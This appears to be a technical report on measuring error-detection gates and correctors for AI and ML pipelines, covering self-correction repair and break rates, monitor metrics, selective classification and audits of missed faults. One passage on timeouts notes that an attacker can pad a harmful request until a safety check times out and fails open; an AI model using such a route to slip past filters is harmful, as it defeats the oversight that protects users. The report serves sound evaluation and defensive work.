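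The new flags were no better than random. The detector flagged 94% of Claude's formation energies, including 94% of the correct ones, and its precision was 28%. Claude's values varied from one answer to the next whether or not the first answer was right, so disagreement wasn't a sign of error.

The detector also had no reference value to pass on, so it could only prompt the model to try again, and just 46% of the flagged answers came out correct. If we treat 46% as the repair rate, then at a precision of 28% this stage does more harm than good once it turns more than about 18% of the right answers it receives into wrong ones. Raising recall had changed the mix of items reaching the corrector and the information that came with them, so the old repair rate no longer applied.

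Comparing detectors by recall alone would have favoured this kind of detector. On stored text, Polat and colleagues compared the database check with a language model acting as judge and two detectors based on repeated answers:

| Detector | Formulas: precision | Formulas: recall | Formation energies: precision | Formation energies: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 51% | 92% | 55% | 31% |
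| Language model as judge | 86% | 71% | 53% | 53% |
| Disagreement between answers | 40% | 85% | 36% | 67% |
| Disagreement in meaning | 31% | 93% | 51% | 57% |

The database check has the lowest recall on formation energies, but it is the only detector that supplies a correct value. About half of its flags on formulas were false alarms, but the full pipeline changed only six right answers to wrong ones. The reference value probably prevented more of these errors by confirming formulas that were already right.

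Repeated answers were more useful for choosing a correction than for triggering one. Generating eight answers and picking the best-ranked one left an error rate of 21% on formation energies, compared with 24% for the database pipeline. However, it took eight times as much compute as a single answer, while the database pipeline took 1.75 times as much. Picking from eight answers works when the model can produce the right value but doesn't do so consistently. For a rare compound whose formula the model never learned, none of the eight is likely to be right.

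### Correction without outside information

Many correctors have no database and just ask a model to look at its answer again. When Polat and colleagues had their four models criticise and revise every answer this way, the error rates for formulas and crystals changed by at most one percentage point. On formation energies, the models fixed 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong, which raised the error rate from 31% to 38%. In a more elaborate version, each model wrote questions to test its own draft, answered them separately and then revised the draft. This lowered the error rate for formulas from 21.7% to 18.8% but didn't help with crystals or formation energies.

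The result agrees with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023), which found that models often fail to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Newer studies are more mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found significant gains on every benchmark when the models were pooled. The gains were largest on logic puzzles in which a model can easily check a proposed solution against all the conditions. Revision removed an average of 66% of the errors on those puzzles.

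From their counts we can work out repair and break rates for a weaker model, DeepSeek V3.1, and the strongest one, Google's Gemini Pro. The hard reasoning tasks come from a benchmark called BBEH, and the expert exam is Humanity's Last Exam:

| Task | DeepSeek: wrong answers repaired | DeepSeek: right answers broken | Gemini: wrong answers repaired | Gemini: right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
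| Logic puzzles | 68% | 0.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 22% | 7% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 11% | 8% | 25% | 3% |
| Expert exam, multiple choice | 17% | 63% | 16% | 27% |

Gemini changed fewer right answers to wrong ones on every task, but it didn't consistently correct a larger share of the wrong ones. On the exam, an older version of Gemini replaced more than a quarter of its right answers with wrong ones. Both models got most of the exam questions wrong at first, so some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

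When faults are as rare as in the running example, even a break rate of 0.5% is too high for a corrector that revises every answer. The gate makes the corrector usable by keeping most sound answers away from it, but the break rate on the answers the gate flags may be higher than 0.5%.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* tested 29 openly available models, and revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on school mathematics. It repaired 381 wrong answers but broke 44 of the 230 it originally had right, a break rate of 19%. On a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy fell with all five wordings of the instruction to revise, and more forceful wordings increased breaks more than repairs.

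The same study tested gates that used the first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising only the answers the gate selected raised it to 86%. For Qwen3-Coder on causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but using the gate left it at 56%. The study calls its gate results exploratory because it couldn't confirm for every setting that the gate had been tested on fresh examples.

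Some apparent repairs only make an answer readable to the grading program. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) point out in *The Calibration Floor* that these programs usually mark an answer wrong if they can't find it in the text, so a revision that puts the same answer in the expected format counts as a repair. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from those in which both versions were readable. Revision seemed to raise the accuracy of two large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, by up to 27.5 percentage points, but the net change among answers readable both times was zero in all five tests, though the tests were small. Models with two billion parameters or fewer changed their actual answers far more often, and often for the worse.

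Polat and colleagues had the same problem with physical constants. Accuracy seemed to rise from 84% to 99% after correction, until an audit found that about 23 of the 29 answers originally counted as errors were correct values in scientific notation that the program had misread. With a better program, accuracy was 95.0% before correction and 95.7% after.

A stronger model may leave its corrector with harder faults. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. DeepSeek, which had answered 94% of the problems correctly, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 29%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer slips in arithmetic and more mistakes in understanding the problem, which are harder to fix. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the difference could be due to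 chance. Li also tested only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many right answers the models would have made wrong.

Models that reason at length before answering catch some of their own mistakes. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that they check individual steps about 19 times per problem and that these checks often lead to a correct final answer. They also review a finished solution about six times, but most of these reviews just restate it. *FoE* (2026), however, found that reflection removes only a small part of the errors. In its test of Qwen3-8B, 67% of the attempted corrections within the first solution were genuine, but in later solutions genuine corrections were no longer the most common kind. The faults that reach a gate have already survived this checking, so asking the same model to check again may achieve little.

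A different model can correct answers much better than the model that wrote them. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), three small models each answered 390 school mathematics problems four times, which gave 1,170 sets of four answers. If the answers in a set disagreed, a checker either chose one or kept the most common answer. When each small model checked its own answers, it fixed 18 results and broke 57. When OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b did the checking with the same instructions, it fixed 61 and broke 2. On two harder sets of problems, self-checking again broke more results than it fixed, while the larger model fixed far more than it broke.

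Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to how much evidence a checker needs before it overrules an answer. Answers with three of the four votes were right 78% of the time, and answers with a single vote were right 10% of the time. Choosing the single-vote answer is therefore justified only if the checker is over 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. The small models were only 1.6 times as likely to do so, and the larger model was 47.5 times as likely. In the running example, the odds that a flagged answer is sound are about 10.5 to 1, so a corrector whose evidence is as weak as the small models' should leave nearly all flagged answers alone.

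The larger checker also came from a different developer and had been trained to reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its size from the effects of these other advantages. It had also helped vet half of the problems, but the gains remained on the other half. The checker couldn't correct unanimous answers because the gate didn't send it any, and on the hardest set 46% of those answers were wrong.

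*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains from correction both with and without outside sources, but the gains are more consistent with them. The evidence favours giving the corrector a reliable fact or using a stronger, separate model. Self-correction is worth testing on tasks where a model can easily check its own answer, as long as the test also counts right answers that the model changes to wrong ones.

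### Passed by the gate or left unchanged

An output may be unchanged because the gate passed it, or because the gate flagged it and the corrector left it alone. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) shows how much the two counts can differ. The system splits long sentences into separate claims for fact-checking. Its gate tests whether each claim makes a single assertion, whether any names or numbers have been lost, and whether any claims repeat each other. A rule-based repairer then splits, completes or deletes claims.

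They compared 8,800 outputs from four models with and without this repair. The share that stayed the same covers all four of their test sets, while the pass rates below are for two of them:

| Model | Unchanged, all sets | Passed, social-media sentences | Passed, Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 28% | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 97% | 78% | 81% |
| Phi-3-mini | 98% | 32% | 84% |
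| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 45% | 83% |

The two sets shown contain 100 and 1,000 sentences, half of each model's 2,200. About 225 of Qwen's outputs on these two sets failed the gate, but only about 57 of its outputs changed across all four sets, so the repairer must have left at least 168 flagged outputs unchanged. About 840 of Gemini's outputs on the two sets passed, but only about 610 stayed the same across all four, so at least 230 changed despite passing. Tran and colleagues attribute such changes to borderline scores and to processing after the check. If they generated the two versions separately, differences in wording between runs would also count as changes.

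Tran and colleagues count an output as missed by the gate if it was unchanged but still contained claims with more than one assertion. They found 836 such outputs (9.5%). But they detect these claims with the same grammatical test the gate uses, so the gate should have flagged most of these outputs. Many of the 836 are probably failed repairs, which should count in the repair rate rather than the gate's recall.

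A pass rate can also change without a change in output quality. In one test, Tran and colleagues replaced the pipeline's model for judging whether two claims were similar. The pass rate fell from 90% to 45%, while the average quality score stayed at 0.973.

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs the gate's verdict and the text from before and after correction. Polat and colleagues had planned to check a sample of repaired formulas by hand to see which had really been fixed and which had only become readable. They couldn't, because their pipeline had saved the verdicts and final answers but not the first drafts.

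## Choosing measures for the whole system

A report on the whole system needs the number of faults that remained, the number of sound answers the pipeline damaged and the number it withheld. It also needs the number of items whose check never finished, and what the pipeline did with them. Accuracy and F1, the usual scores for a gate, contain none of these. Suppose three teams use the running example's gate but handle flagged items differently. Out of a million items, they get these results:

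| What happens to flagged items | Faults remaining | Sound answers damaged | Sound answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model rewrites them | 145 | 500 | 0 |
| The system refuses them | 50 | 0 | 9,990 |
| The corrector has crashed and returns them unchanged | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The gate has an accuracy of 99.0% and an F1 score of 0.16 in every row, because both scores depend only on its verdicts. Accuracy is a poor measure even for the gate alone, since a gate that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%.

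### When a check doesn't finish

If the gate crashes or times out, a pipeline that fails open releases the unchecked item, and one that fails closed blocks it. If the gate in the running example times out on 2% of items, regardless of their content, failing open releases 20 faults and failing closed withholds 19,980 good answers. Failing closed is better only if a released fault is at least about 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal.

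Timeouts may not be random, though. If long prompts slow the gate, an attacker can pad a harmful request until the check times out. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 faulty items time out this way and the total number of timeouts stays the same. The gate's recall is still 95% on the checks it completes, but only 66.5% on all faulty items. Failing closed is now better if a released fault is more than about 66 times as bad as a refusal.

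According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filter for its hosted OpenAI models fails open, so a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The response has the same success code and the same kind of finish reason as a filtered one, and only an error object in the filter results distinguishes it. Microsoft advises developers to check for that object. An application that doesn't check will count unfiltered answers as answers that passed.

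A gate that fails closed needs something safe to fall back on. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tests such a gate on a simulated chemical plant where a language model sets purity targets every five minutes. The gate copies the simulation, runs it 30 minutes ahead, and blocks the target if it would break one of nine safety limits or if the simulation fails. The gate replaces a blocked target with the last one it accepted, and if there is none, the run ends. Under one set of operating conditions, all 50 runs ended at the first step because the operators' purity target was exactly on a safety limit and the plant's ordinary controller overshot it very slightly.

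The number of blocks is a poor measure of what this gate achieved. Of its 590 blocks, 318 replaced a target that differed from the operators' specification, 221 replaced the specification with itself, and 51 ended the run. Rosenthal cautions that the gate's 100% detection rate was true by construction, because the same simulation supplied both the verdicts and the labels. The gate passed the early steps of a slow drift away from the specification, since each step looked safe for the next 30 minutes. Comparing the plant with and without the gate is more informative. In the conditions where the drift was worst, the gate cut the median accumulated control error from 6.40 to 0.49.

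### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for this kind of comparison. A monitor, in their terms, is a gate that watches a model and raises an alert when the model seems to be wrong. Let S be a score for how safe the consequences of an output are, and M a score for how much of its task the system completes. Averaged over all inputs, the measures are

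safety gain = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)

residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)

availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. In the simplest version, S is 0 when the model is wrong and the monitor stays silent, M is 0 when the model is right and the monitor raises an alert, and both are otherwise 1. The measures then reduce to quantities from the error equation:

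safety gain = e0 · r_d

residual hazard = e0 · (1 − r_d)

availability cost = (1 − e0) · φ

This version suits a pipeline that refuses every flagged item. For a rewriter, S also has to reflect failed repairs and damaged answers, so the results depend on how bad the damage is. If we count each damaged answer once, as either a hazard or a loss of service, the running example gives these figures per million items:

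| Corrector | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Rewriter, if damaged answers are as harmful as faults | 355 | 645 | 0 |
| Rewriter, if damaged answers are useless but harmless | 855 | 145 | 500 |

Safety gain is negative when a pipeline does more harm than it prevents.

Guerin and colleagues scored each of two monitors twice, first as a classifier of the model's errors and then by what happened to the vehicle. One was for a simulated car whose camera system had to spot a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. It stopped the car when the image contrast was too low or detected objects appeared implausibly. They ran 53 simulations with smoke, sun flare, noise and other disturbances. The other was for a drone that must make an emergency landing in a city. It took a closer look at each landing zone the model proposed and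 rejected any that contained a road or building.

| Test | Share of the hazard removed | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Car, scored on detection errors | 76% | 6.5% |
| Car, scored on accidents | 50% | 80% |
| Drone, scored on unsafe zones rejected | 81% | Not measured |
| Drone, scored on the landing zone chosen | 34% | Not measured |

The car's availability cost is so much higher in the second test because an alert stopped the car for the rest of the simulation, so one false alarm in an early frame made it unavailable in every later frame. A real car could set off again, so the 80% is probably too pessimistic. But a per-frame error rate would be too optimistic for any system in which one false alarm ends the task, such as an AI agent that abandons a long job at the first flag.

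Wrongly rejecting a good landing zone could be dangerous, because if no acceptable zone was left, the drone cut its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The classifier score did not count false alarms, so it did not reflect this danger. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, also favours evaluating monitors inside the system, for example by running the same scenarios with and without them and counting the accidents avoided and the unnecessary interventions.

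None of the three measures is enough alone. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a model that locates the runway in images taken during landing. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, another checked simple image properties such as brightness, and a third checked the model's internal features. An alert from any monitor rejected the image. Together, the monitors lowered the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, with an availability cost of 0.311.

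The monitors halved the hazard, but they rejected 41% of all images to do it. Dividing the wrong and right predictions they rejected by the total of each gives a recall of 48% and a false-positive rate of 39%. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have lowered the hazard to about 0.12. The results on deliberately degraded images are even easier to misread. Under heavy noise, the residual hazard was zero because the image monitor rejected every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

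### Risk and coverage

Research on classifiers with a reject option, also called selective classification, shows this trade-off with a risk-coverage curve, which *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener. Coverage is the share of items the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Changing the threshold traces the curve, and a team can then read off the risk at a coverage it can accept. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for example, reports risk at coverages of 80% and 90%.

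Those levels suit tasks where errors are common. With refusal as the corrector, the four gate settings from the threshold table above give this curve:

| Coverage | Faults released per million items |
|---|---|
| 100% (no gate) | 1,000 |
| 99.92% | 400 |
| 99.82% | 200 |
| 99.41% | 100 |
| 98.91% | 50 |

All the useful settings are between 98.9% and 100%, so a report at 90% coverage would describe a system that nobody would deploy.

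Selective risk has the number of answers in its denominator, which can make systems with different coverage hard to compare. Suppose one system answers 90% of its items and gets 5% of those wrong, while another answers 50% and gets 6% wrong. The second has the higher selective risk, but it releases errors on only 3% of all items, compared with 4.5% for the first. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the share of all items on which the system releases an error the generalized risk:

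generalized risk = selective risk × coverage

Researchers often summarise a whole curve by the area under it, and the choice of risk affects that area too. Under selective risk, a high-confidence error counts heavily because at low coverage it is averaged with few other answers. If one of 100 answers ranked by confidence is wrong, moving it from 50th place to first makes the area about seven times as large under selective risk, but only twice as large under generalized risk. When Traub and colleagues switched to generalized risk, the ranking of confidence methods changed substantially on five of six datasets.

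A system that refuses everything has a generalized risk of zero, so this measure needs to be reported with coverage. Neither kind of curve accounts for a corrector. For a pipeline that rewrites some items and refuses others, a team can plot all bad outputs, including those the corrector damaged, against the share of items refused.

### Non-answers and a test of a whole gate

Coverage also depends on what counts as an answer. The chemistry study's error rate, for example, was far higher when answers without a readable formula counted as failures. Counting every non-answer as a failure prevents a system from improving its score by producing output that nobody can check. But it also scores a polite refusal the same as a harmful answer, so the report should also give the number of non-answers.

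*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) applies this practice to a gate for the memories that AI assistants store about their users. The gate looks for memories that record hearsay as fact, such as when a user says that someone mentioned Alice's promotion and the assistant stores the promotion as established. If the gate can't match a memory to its source, it labels the memory uncheckable instead of passing it. Kwon counts an unusable reply from a language model detector as a miss, because the gate ignores such replies in operation.

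A low flag rate can also mean that a memory system stored little or that its memories were hard to check. Kwon therefore reports the flag rate with the share of uncheckable memories and the share of sources for which the system stored nothing. In a test on ten pieces of hearsay, the memory software mem0 stored a memory for eight and nothing for the other two. The gate flagged five of the eight memories.

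The detectors inside the gate look good when tested separately. They search for words that signal negation, doubt or a source, and on sentences annotated by experts they had these scores:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 89% | 94% |
| Hedges such as "might" | 89% | 66% |
| Attribution to a source | 91% | 49% |
| Conditions such as "if" | 61% | 67% |

Kwon then ran the whole gate on 4,800 machine-written sentences from news summaries. Three people had checked each sentence for errors, and the gate blocked 37.5% of the sentences that all three had called clean.

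This is partly because the gate was designed to detect different faults from the ones the annotators marked. News summaries can normally leave out "according to the AP", but a memory that leaves out its source may mislead the assistant later. The attribution detector can therefore correctly flag a missing source in a sentence that the gate should not block. Kwon also points out that most errors in this collection are invented facts, which the gate isn't designed to detect. That would explain why the gate missed errors, but not why it blocked clean sentences.

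The test also exposed two defects that none of the project's own test sets had revealed. Before Kwon fixed them, the gate blocked 65% of the clean sentences. Some checks read words from neighbouring sentences, so a "not" in one sentence could make the gate treat the next one as a denial. The word list also contained "says" but not "say", so the gate blocked a sentence with "german media say" that it would have passed with "says". Fixing both defects made the gate better at picking out the only kind of error in the collection that it targets.

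The 37.5% comes from news summaries, which have different conventions from real memories, so it does not estimate the false-positive rate on those memories. The gate's results also varied between collections of memories. Its precision was 73% on the examples used to set its thresholds and 34% on memories drawn from business emails. Of the 29 bad memories from the emails, 27 contained invented or inferred claims, and only two had lost a caveat of the kind the gate is meant to detect.

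### Counting errors by direction and severity

A single total for serious errors can hide an increase in the most dangerous kind. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) presents a pipeline for correcting severe mistakes in medical image classification. The base classifier assigns each image a probability for every diagnosis. An error detector uses these probabilities to predict whether the top diagnosis is wrong. If it predicts an error, an error-type classifier predicts whether the mistake is mild, such as confusing two benign conditions, or severe, such as confusing benign with malignant. If the predicted mistake is severe, the pipeline switches to the most probable diagnosis in the opposite category. Otherwise it keeps the original label.

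On 1,512 images of skin lesions, severe errors fell from 220 to 145, a reduction of 34.1%. The paper's own breakdown shows where the reduction came from:

| Error | Skin, before | Skin, after | Prostate, before | Prostate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign called malignant | 153 | 75 | 55 | 52 |
| Malignant called benign | 67 | 70 | 136 | 115 |
| Wrong benign type | 64 | 78 | – | – |
| Wrong malignant type or grade | 30 | 27 | 479 | 487 |

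All of the improvement on skin lesions came from fewer false alarms about cancer. Missed cancers rose by three, which could easily be chance, but there was no sign in the test that the pipeline makes them less common. We would expect these counts if the pipeline mostly switched labels from malignant to benign, which corrects a false alarm when the lesion is benign but causes a missed cancer when it isn't.

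Reducing false alarms still matters because it could spare patients anxiety and unnecessary biopsies. The correction reduced the number of benign lesions labelled malignant by 78 and raised the number of exactly correct diagnoses from 1,198 to 1,262. It took only 0.1 milliseconds per image and did not require retraining the base classifier.

Mild errors on skin lesions rose from 94 to 105, which Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates interpret as a good sign. They argue that when the pipeline can't fully correct a severe error, it may still reduce it to a mild one, for example by replacing a benign label on a malignant lesion with the wrong malignant type. The results for benign lesions fit this explanation, since severe errors fell by 78 and mild ones rose by 14. But among malignant lesions, mild errors fell by three, severe errors rose by three, and the number of correct diagnoses didn't change,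 so the explanation doesn't fit those cases.

The skin pipeline avoids 78 false alarms but misses three more cancers. If we ignore mild errors, this is an improvement only when a missed cancer is less than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. A clinic that considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad should reject the pipeline on these counts, despite the 34.1% reduction.

On the images of prostate tissue samples, missed cancers, the dangerous kind of error, did fall, from 136 to 115. False alarms also fell slightly, so severe errors decreased however the two are weighted. Here the explanation that severe errors turned into mild ones also fits malignant tissue. The 21 fewer missed cancers correspond to a net increase of 13 correct grades and eight wrong ones.

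The prostate pipeline did this with a much weaker error detector. The detector's predictions had a correlation of only 0.09 with the classifier's actual errors, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.42 for the skin detector. But the pipeline switches a label only if the error-type classifier also predicts a severe mistake, and that classifier's correlation was 0.84 for prostate images and 0.70 for skin lesions. A team comparing only the error detectors would have expected the skin pipeline to be better at preventing missed cancers.

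The counts for each direction are still net changes. The skin pipeline may have corrected some missed cancers and caused new misses, so the report also needs each image's label before and after correction.

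## Estimating missed faults when most items are never checked

Recall is the hardest rate to measure in a running pipeline, because reviewers usually check only flagged items. The gate in the running example flags 10,940 of a million items. Reviewers who check every flagged item find 950 faults and can calculate the gate's precision exactly, but they don't see the 50 faults among the 989,060 items it passed. If they count only the faults they know about, they get a recall of 100%, when the true figure is 95%. If users complain about five of the missed faults, the estimate drops only to 99.5%.

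A gate that misses nearly everything can have an equally clean record. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read all of them confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, a language model acting as a judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. These notes had no effect on the gate, which reacted only to crashes and failed hard-coded checks.

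### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to people who screened positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

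Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But the 5 missed cancers were found by biopsying only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans, so those 400 patients probably have about 50 cancers. The 100 patients with abnormal scans probably have about 67. The corrected recall is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. For a gate, it becomes

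recall = F · a / (F · a + P · b)

where F is the number of flagged items, P is the number of passed items, and a and b are the shares of faulty items among those that reviewers checked in each group.

The formula assumes that, within each group, an item's chance of being checked doesn't depend on whether it is faulty. A random sample meets this condition, but user complaints don't. Suppose users complain about 200 passed answers, and ten of those answers are faulty. Treating the complaints as a random sample would give b = 5%, which implies more than 49,000 missed faults and a recall of 2%.

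Precision is easier to estimate because it concerns only flagged items. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values, which include precision, are unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked, but can be biased if other information about the patient also affects that decision. A team that reviews only the most alarming flags will therefore probably overestimate its gate's precision.

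Kwon used a suitable design to audit the gate for AI memories. The gate had flagged 406 memories and passed 1,009. Kwon drew 150 at random from each group, mixed them, and labelled 101 of the 300 without seeing which ones the gate had flagged. Kwon then weighted each label by the number of memories it represented.

The correction removes the bias, but the result can depend on a few misses. If the 40 biopsies in Cronin and Vickers' example had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 87%, and if they had found none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test in which the corrected recall was 100%, because none of the women who tested negative and had the definitive examination had the disease. A single case among those women would have lowered the figure to 70%.

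### What a random audit can show

Only about one in 20,000 of the items that the running example's gate passes is faulty. Suppose the team checks every flagged item and a random 10,000 of the passed ones. On average, the sample contains half a fault, and the possible results are as follows:

| Faults found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated recall | Lowest recall the audit supports |
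|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | 76% |
| 1 | 30% | 91% | 67% |
| 2 | 8% | 83% | 60% |

No row gives the true recall of 95%, because each fault in the sample stands for 99 in the traffic.

The last column uses 95% confidence limits. When a sample of n items contains no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n, because at that rate only 5% of samples of that size would contain no faults. Here the limit is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 297 missed faults among the 989,060 passed items. The gate caught 950, so its recall could be as low as 950 / (950 + 297), or 76%.

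Supporting a higher recall takes a larger sample:

| Recall to support | Fault-free checks needed | Chance of a fault-free sample if recall is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 10,000 | 60% |
| 90% | 28,000 | 24% |
| 95% | 59,000 | 5% |

At one minute per item, 28,000 checks would take one person about 12 weeks. Even then, a gate with 95% recall would probably fail the test, because the sample would contain 1.4 faults on average. The team could allow for a few faults by using a larger sample, but it would need around 150,000 checks for a four-in-five chance of showing that this gate's recall is at least 90%.

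### Sampling risky items more often

A team can find more missed faults for the same effort by sampling risky items more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Each fault found counts as one divided by the chance that the audit would select that item:

estimated missed faults = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over all faults found

Suppose 20,000 passed items scored just below the running example's threshold, and these contain 40 of the 50 missed faults. The team checks 5,000 of these items and 5,000 of the other 969,060 passed items. Near the threshold, it checks one item in four, so each fault found there counts as four. It finds about ten, for an estimate of 40 missed faults. About 95% of the time, it will find no faults among the other items, and the estimated recall is then 96%, close to the true 95%.

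This audit usually gives a better estimate than a uniform one, but it supports a weaker guarantee. Even if a check of 5,000 lower-scoring items finds no faults, there could still be up to 581 among the unchecked ones, and recall could be as low as about 60%. If the gate gives some faults very low scores, sampling near the threshold won't find them.

Pinterest uses weighted sampling to estimate what share of its users' views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and its risk score. A small constant added to the score gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Reweighting can't correct for faulty items that had no chance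 of being selected.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide items into groups, sample each group in proportion to its size, and favour items with high risk scores within each group. On 342,035 decisions with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 3,200 random ones. The gain depends on how well the risk scores predict errors. On a small set of breast cancer data, favouring high-risk items without grouping them did no better than random sampling, but combining the two methods did better.

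The error rate in Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's data is almost 90 times the fault rate among passed items in the running example, so a safety team may not get the same gain. The gate's own score may also be a poor guide to where the missed faults are, since every one of them scored below the threshold. Using a different model's score may help find more of them.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a related method to estimate how often language models fail, at rates as low as a few in 100,000, from a single labelled batch of 1,024 outputs. The estimates mostly agreed with direct counts, but they were far too low where the sampling hardly covered the failures and far too high when one rare failure dominated the result. A single fault found among the low-scoring items would have a similar effect on the audit above, because it would count as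 194 faults.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift their sampling budget towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure, using signals from inside the model as it writes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparisons of such methods should account for the different consequences of underestimates, which can hide a real problem, and overestimates, which can waste auditors' time. All three papers estimate how often the model itself fails. To estimate how often faults get past a gate, a team would have to define the rare event as a faulty output that the gate passes.

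### Using a second detector

A second gate can search the items that the first gate passed for possible faults. If it has 90% recall, a 2% false-positive rate, and errors independent of the first gate's, it flags about 19,800 of those items, including 45 of the 50 missed faults. A random sample of the same size would contain about one of them.

The overlap between the gates also gives an estimate of the faults that neither caught. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of a second catch already have marks. If the gates err independently, the first gate catches the same share of the second gate's faults as of all faults:

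recall of the first gate = faults caught by both / faults caught by the second

In the running example, this is 855 / 900, or 95%.

The estimate of the first gate's recall is too high if the gates tend to miss the same faults. It exceeds the true recall by c / r2, where c is the covariance of the gates' errors and r2 is the second gate's recall. In Yang's data on two Anthropic judges, the second judge caught 501 harmful actions and the first caught 471 of those, which gives an estimated recall of 94% for the first judge. Its true recall was 89.5%. The same method would estimate that about two harmful actions got past both judges, but 29 did.

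A random audit of the items that both gates passed can reveal shared misses if it is large enough. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a case without such an audit. It extends Begg and Greenes' correction to a study in which 403 men had three screening tests for prostate cancer, and a positive result on any test led to a recommended biopsy. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had found a suspicious area on his scan. The correction applies his result to the other 220. The paper repeats the standard advice to examine a random share of the people who test negative.

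### Planting known faults

A team can also plant faults of its own and count how many the gate catches. The team knows where these faults are, so nobody has to search for the misses. If the gate catches 950 of 1,000 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on such faults runs from about 93.5% to 96.3%. This estimate applies to real faults only if the planted ones are equally hard to detect.

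Faults created for a test may be easier to catch than real ones. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, tests 21 evaluators, each a language model that looks for one kind of failure. The team created 570 severe failures, and the evaluators caught all of them. But the team had made each failure unambiguous and dropped borderline cases, and some of the models that wrote the failures also served as judges. Rohlfs and colleagues call the result a check on severe cases, "not a population recall estimate".

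The missing borderline cases matter because the team had just changed the evaluators to reduce false alarms. Most evaluators now had to fail an answer in several runs before raising a flag, and many had new instructions to pass judgement calls. If these changes reduced recall, we would expect the loss to be among borderline faults. The number of confirmed failures that the evaluators flagged on a separate benchmark rose from 24 to 43, which is some evidence against a large loss.

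Planted faults can also be harder than real ones. Kwon compared a rule-based gate with a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, on two sets of AI memories. One contained real output from a memory system, and the other contained phrasings written to be difficult:

| Detector | Recall on written examples | Recall on real memories |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based gate | 58% | 95% |
| Language model judge | 92% | 30% |

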